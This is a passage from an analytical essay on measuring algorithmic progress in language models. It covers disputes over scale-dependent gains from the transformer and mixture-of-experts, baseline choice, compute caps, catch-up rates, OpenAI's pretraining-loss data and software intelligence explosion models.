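Gundlach and colleagues date the 22,000-fold gain from 2012, but it covers the period from 2014. Their LSTM baseline is still reasonable for 2014, so the 6.5-fold shortfall does not need to change. If the period did start in 2012, Epoch's rate would compound to about 200,000-fold over eleven years, and the shortfall would be nearly 60-fold.

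They also contrast their small-scale results with a 60-fold gain for the transformer, which they wrongly attribute to Ho and colleagues, whose own estimates were under 10-fold. The figure comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and is for English-to-French translation. The transformer needed 61 times less compute on that task than a recurrent system from 2014, but only 9 times less than one published a year before the transformer.

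With the correct figure, the two teams roughly agree about small models but disagree about large ones. Ho and colleagues' equation gives the transformer a gain of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP, close to the 7.2 they calculated for 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023 is 352. Part of the disagreement may come from how the gains are attributed, since in Ho and colleagues' equation the transformer's growing advantage can be counted as an effect of time.

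### How far the lines can be trusted

No one has observed a 352-fold gain. In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho objected that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, or 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extended to 10^23. The fitted lines reproduce the two scale-dependent factors, about 1,300-fold together, if a leading model of 2023 used 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM would then need more than 10^25 FLOP to match that model, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiment used. If the LSTM used 10^22 FLOP instead, the same lines would give a gain of only about 220-fold.

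Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. They held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch's 22,000 lies inside that range, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the account omits any innovations. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain across the whole range. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it does not cover the possibility that the lines bend at larger scales.

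A badly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the transformer's advantage. To reduce this risk, the team removed dropout, which guards against overfitting but made the LSTM worse on large datasets, and checked that a second layer did not help. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. The translation results give some reason for concern, since the transformer's advantage was much smaller against the newer recurrent system. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which may have understated the transformer's advantage because transformers probably gain more from long contexts.

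Ho and colleagues had already cited work showing that transformers and LSTMs scale differently, so these experiments are not the only evidence that transformers scale better. The size of the gain at the frontier is much less certain.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which could account for some or all of the shortfall. They cite a study in which the efficiency of most common web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three, but its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their best dataset. Gundlach and colleagues' total also leaves out tokenizers and post-training, though Epoch's figure omits post-training too.

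### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it can have far more parameters without a matching increase in compute. This design is hard to test in very small models, so Gundlach and colleagues assigned it a constant gain of 2 based on the literature.

That estimate may be too low, and the gain may not be constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from the research nonprofit Forethought, cites two studies in which the advantage over an ordinary model keeps growing with compute. Their estimates of the gain differ widely, with one finding a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, but both support the view that it depends on scale.

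Replacing 2 with 7 in the reconstruction would raise the 2023 total to about 11,800-fold and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. But this would probably overstate the gains in 2023 models, because Gundlach and colleagues note that better ways of scaling the number of experts came after the period they studied.

Some innovations lose value as compute grows. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large enough ones. If that holds generally, small experiments will overstate the gains from some data improvements, just as they understate the gain from the transformer.

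Ho found the case for scale dependence persuasive but incomplete. He gave the experiments considerable weight but did not want to rely too heavily on one paper, and he noted that the degree of scale dependence might change at larger scales. The yearly gain in the version he read, 2.23-fold, was well below his own best guess of about tenfold for all software progress, including post-training. He concluded that better data and scale-dependent innovations both matter, and that neither clearly accounts for the numbers. He wrote that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the likelier explanation.

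## What the dispute means for extrapolating progress

As long as training compute keeps growing at its past pace, a forecaster can extend the measured trend without knowing what caused it. The cause matters when compute grows more slowly, or when the forecast covers developers who never train at the frontier.

### Time or compute

Suppose a new method's compute-equivalent gain is 10 at 10^20 FLOP and grows as C^0.35, roughly as the transformer's did in the MIT experiments. Suppose too that leading developers multiply their compute by 4.1 each year. The gain then rises by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or 1.64, every year. After five years, the largest runs use about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the gain is 118. Anyone who compares each year's best model with the old method will measure progress of 64% a year, which halves the compute needed for a given performance every 17 months, even though nobody has invented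 anything in the meantime.

New inventions would add to this. Let γ be the yearly growth in the logarithm of the gain that they would bring at constant compute, δ the exponent (0.35 here) and k the yearly growth in ln C (1.41 for a 4.1-fold increase). Then

measured rate = γ + δk

An eight-month halving time is a continuous rate of 1.04 a year. Old inventions contribute δk = 0.49 to that rate, and new ones contribute the remaining 0.55. The table compares a forecast that extends the eight-month trend by date with one that uses this split.

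| Yearly growth in compute | Halving time, by date | Halving time, with the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2-fold | 8 months | 10.5 months |
| None | 8 months | 15 months |

If compute stopped growing for five years, a forecast based on date alone would give a 181-fold gain, while one that divides progress between time and compute would give a 15-fold gain. It is hard to tell from the historical record which is right, because compute grew as time passed.

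### The choice of reference algorithm

Even when compute grows steadily, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series gains about 63% a year against LSTMs. Its gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero. Against transformers that follow Kaplan's split between parameters and data, the growth rate itself changes with scale.

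The models improve by the same amount whichever baseline they are compared with. On the fitted line for modern transformers, 4.1 times more compute cuts reducible loss by about 12%. All of that reduction counts as compute when the baseline is a dense transformer, but part of it counts as algorithmic progress when the baseline is an LSTM, because an LSTM would have needed much more than 4.1 times the compute to improve as much.

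The exact figure of zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain, but the broader conclusion does not. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress measured against a fixed old algorithm can keep growing exponentially even when current methods are not improving. To predict next year's models, a forecaster needs a rate measured against this year's methods, because a rate measured against LSTMs mostly shows how much more compute would be needed without the transformer.

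### If compute stops growing

Forethought used the first version of the MIT paper to estimate what past progress would have looked like at constant compute. With compute growing as it did, the paper's curves imply a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, or a halving time of about 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, they imply a 155-fold gain, or a halving time of about 13 months.

Revision has changed the fixed-compute figure less than the total for leading models. The total for leading models in 2023 fell by half, but the paper's latest curves still give a gain of about 160-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The transformer experiments reach that budget, so only the LSTM's line has to extend beyond the data.

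But the 13-month halving time does not apply to every fixed compute budget. At 10^22 FLOP, the latest curves give an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over the same eight years, which means the required compute halved every eight months. A developer with that budget throughout would have gained the transformer's full large-scale advantage as soon as the architecture appeared.

Neither rate describes a freeze that began today, because developers already have the transformer, which supplies most of the 155-fold gain. The other innovations in the latest reconstruction add up to a 2.6-fold gain over eight years, or one halving in almost six years. That rate leaves out better training data. Patel and Han included data, and their comparison also excludes the switch to transformers because it began with GPT-2. At 10^19 FLOP, their separate gains for data and recipes multiply to a halving about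 every 13 months, or somewhat slower if the two gains overlap. Their rate is probably the better guide to a freeze, though they worked with far less compute than any leading developer uses.

Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress than this. If every innovation worked equally well at every scale, researchers would be drawing on one pool of ideas, and past rates of progress would be some evidence of how much is left in it. If innovations depend on scale, each increase in compute opens a new pool. There may be more ideas that matter at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP than at 10^22, or more powerful ones, and few people have had the compute to look for them. Forethought draws an analogy to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain but lets people do many things that no other primate can.

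The argument is a good reason for wider error bars, but no measurements support it. It also helps less in a long freeze in scale, when researchers would be using up the improvements available at one scale and could not reach those at the next.

### Small developers, small tests and compute caps

Scale-dependent innovations favour developers with large budgets. On the MIT team's latest curves, the efficiency gain since the LSTM is about 160-fold for training at 10^18 FLOP, one-twentieth of the gain at 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed.

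Patel and Han add that the main value of better architectures may be that they make large runs possible. Larger models run out of memory, or their training becomes unstable, and much research has gone into solving these problems. A developer who never trains at that scale gains little from this research. Its value also cannot be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, because a method that has stopped improving will not catch up however much compute it is given.

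As hardware gets cheaper, however, small developers can afford larger training runs and use the innovations that need them. Magic, a company without a large cluster of chips, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost about $0.5 million and used roughly half of GPT-3's training compute, or more than 10^23 FLOP. Magic's compute advantage ranged from 45-fold on test text from research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. Some of it may reflect different aims, because developers often train a model for longer than is compute-optimal to make it cheaper to run.

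Scale dependence makes small tests misleading as well. An innovation might have a gain of 0.8 at 10^18 FLOP, which wastes a fifth of the compute. If its gain grows as C^0.35, it reaches 20 at 10^22 FLOP, but a team that tested it only at the smaller budget would discard it. Testing at several budgets and comparing slopes would reveal the growth, but would take much more compute. In his 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem of innovations that look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

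Small tests may also miss the gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A model too weak to succeed even occasionally gets no rewards to learn from. For this reason, Forethought thinks reasoning training is probably scale-dependent, but it knows of no experiment that measures how the gain from this training grows with compute.

The dispute affects how long a legal limit on training runs would stay effective. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP, whose drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capped run in five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, so the drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms. If the compute needed instead halves every 13 months, the capped run would match one of only about 2.4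 × 10^25 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters thought, and that the case for restricting research is weaker.

The same reasoning counts against plans to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. Forethought's example is the proposal *AI 2040*, in which training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. At large enough scale, even a bad implementation of a scale-dependent method clearly beats the old method, so researchers would find the new one hard to overlook.

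Some developers have suggested limits on loss in place of compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improved, because a more efficient method would reach it with less compute. But it would not account for later stages of training, since pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

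### Newer estimates of the rate

Most estimates that include recent models are faster than eight months. They also measure different things.

The fastest estimate comes from Aaron Scher in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once one model has reached it. He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average with weights he chose himself was about 60-fold. He expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

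Critics objected that the slopes varied too much to trust. They ranged from about twofold a year at one score level to 30,000-fold a year at another. The twofold line joined two models released five weeks apart. A single pair of models can produce an absurd rate. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million.

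Another objection was that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B used unusually large amounts of compute for their performance, which made it easy for later models to beat them. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. That answers the objection, but other problems remain. Later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

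Models can also catch up quickly through methods that do little to improve the best models. Distillation can copy a large model's abilities with little compute, but it does not show how to surpass that model with the same compute it used. Scher's figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly capabilities spread than of how quickly the best models improve.

Ho's article lists two other estimates that mostly reflect pre-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found a threefold saving a year, almost the same as the original rate. Ho and a different group of colleagues (2025) got estimates that varied by more than a factor of three depending on the method: a sixfold saving with their main method, 10-fold by comparing models directly and 20-fold with a simpler regression.

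| Estimate | Yearly saving | Halving time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3-fold | 8 months | Pre-training, by perplexity, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold (2 to 40) | 7.6 months | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and other colleagues (2025) | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 4.6 months | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher (2025) | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | Catching up on benchmarks, with some post-training |
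| Ho's guess (2026) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months | All training, including post-training |

Epoch's eight-month estimate probably understates software progress as a whole because it leaves out post-training. Ho cites an estimate that post-training alone gave early reasoning models about a 10-fold gain on some benchmarks. It is harder to say whether pre-training progress has sped up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other figures close to Epoch's rate: a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold a year from a study of open models that corrected for falling hardware prices. Neither figure measures the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed loss, so they support Epoch's rate only weakly.

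### OpenAI's pretraining loss

More direct evidence on pre-training came in November 2026, when Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before and about 14% a year afterwards.

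This rate of improvement in models cannot be read as a rate of algorithmic progress. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, better data or better algorithms, and the chart does not separate their effects. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires each model's training compute and a scaling curve for at least one method. For example, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, so the ratio of their training compute would give the combined gain from data and algorithms from one model to the other.

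In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) proposed an explanation for the steep line that needs no speed-up in research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the compute it had acquired in the meantime. gw presented this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, without claiming that it was definitely true. If it is right, some of the gains in the steep period came from research done during the flat years before it, and neither slope is a good basis for extrapolation.

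The years of flat loss fit poorly with a trend that depends only on time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, progress over that period should be equivalent to using roughly 20 times more compute. OpenAI may have used the savings to make its models cheaper instead of better, or its methods may have improved more slowly than the trend. Nobody outside the company can tell without the compute figures.

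The measurements have problems too. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to raise the loss per token, so without a correction the early years would look flatter than they were. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the shape of the curve, and a tokenizer change in 2024 could not have caused a bend in 2026.

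### Research by AI systems

If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Models of it depend on r, the returns to research, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and the same hardware can then run enough additional AI researchers to make the next doubling come sooner. Existing estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

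Ho thinks these estimates of r need two corrections, one raising it and the other lowering it. Many of the estimates assume that software progress is threefold a year. If it is really 10-fold, the same research effort achieved more, so r should be higher. Ho says it should be several times higher, but the change in rate alone raises it by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The second correction lowers r because the estimates attribute all of the progress to research, though some of it came from using old inventions with more training compute, which AI researchers could not do if compute were fixed.

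The corrections cancel if growing compute caused about 52% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's fixed-compute calculation gives a similar share, since going from 155-fold to 21,400-fold accounts for 49% of the total. The match is partly luck, because it depends on the choice of 10^18 FLOP and applies a share from pre-training to all software. Still, it shows why the net effect is hard to determine. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did, but does not rule it out.

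Better data could weaken the compute bottleneck. Ho suggests that AI researchers might make rapid progress just by building better environments for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han mention a similar possibility for pre-training, where automated researchers could try many ways of filtering text and keep whatever works. Neither route is certain to avoid the bottleneck, since the value of better data may depend on scale.

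Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. When a company compares its new recipe with the previous one at the same budget, any innovation that both recipes contain cancels out, so the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM does not affect the figures. This is a good defence of rates that companies measure internally, but not of estimates of r that rely on Epoch's historical trend, which reaches back to the LSTM. Davidson asks companies to publish their measurements so that outsiders can check them.
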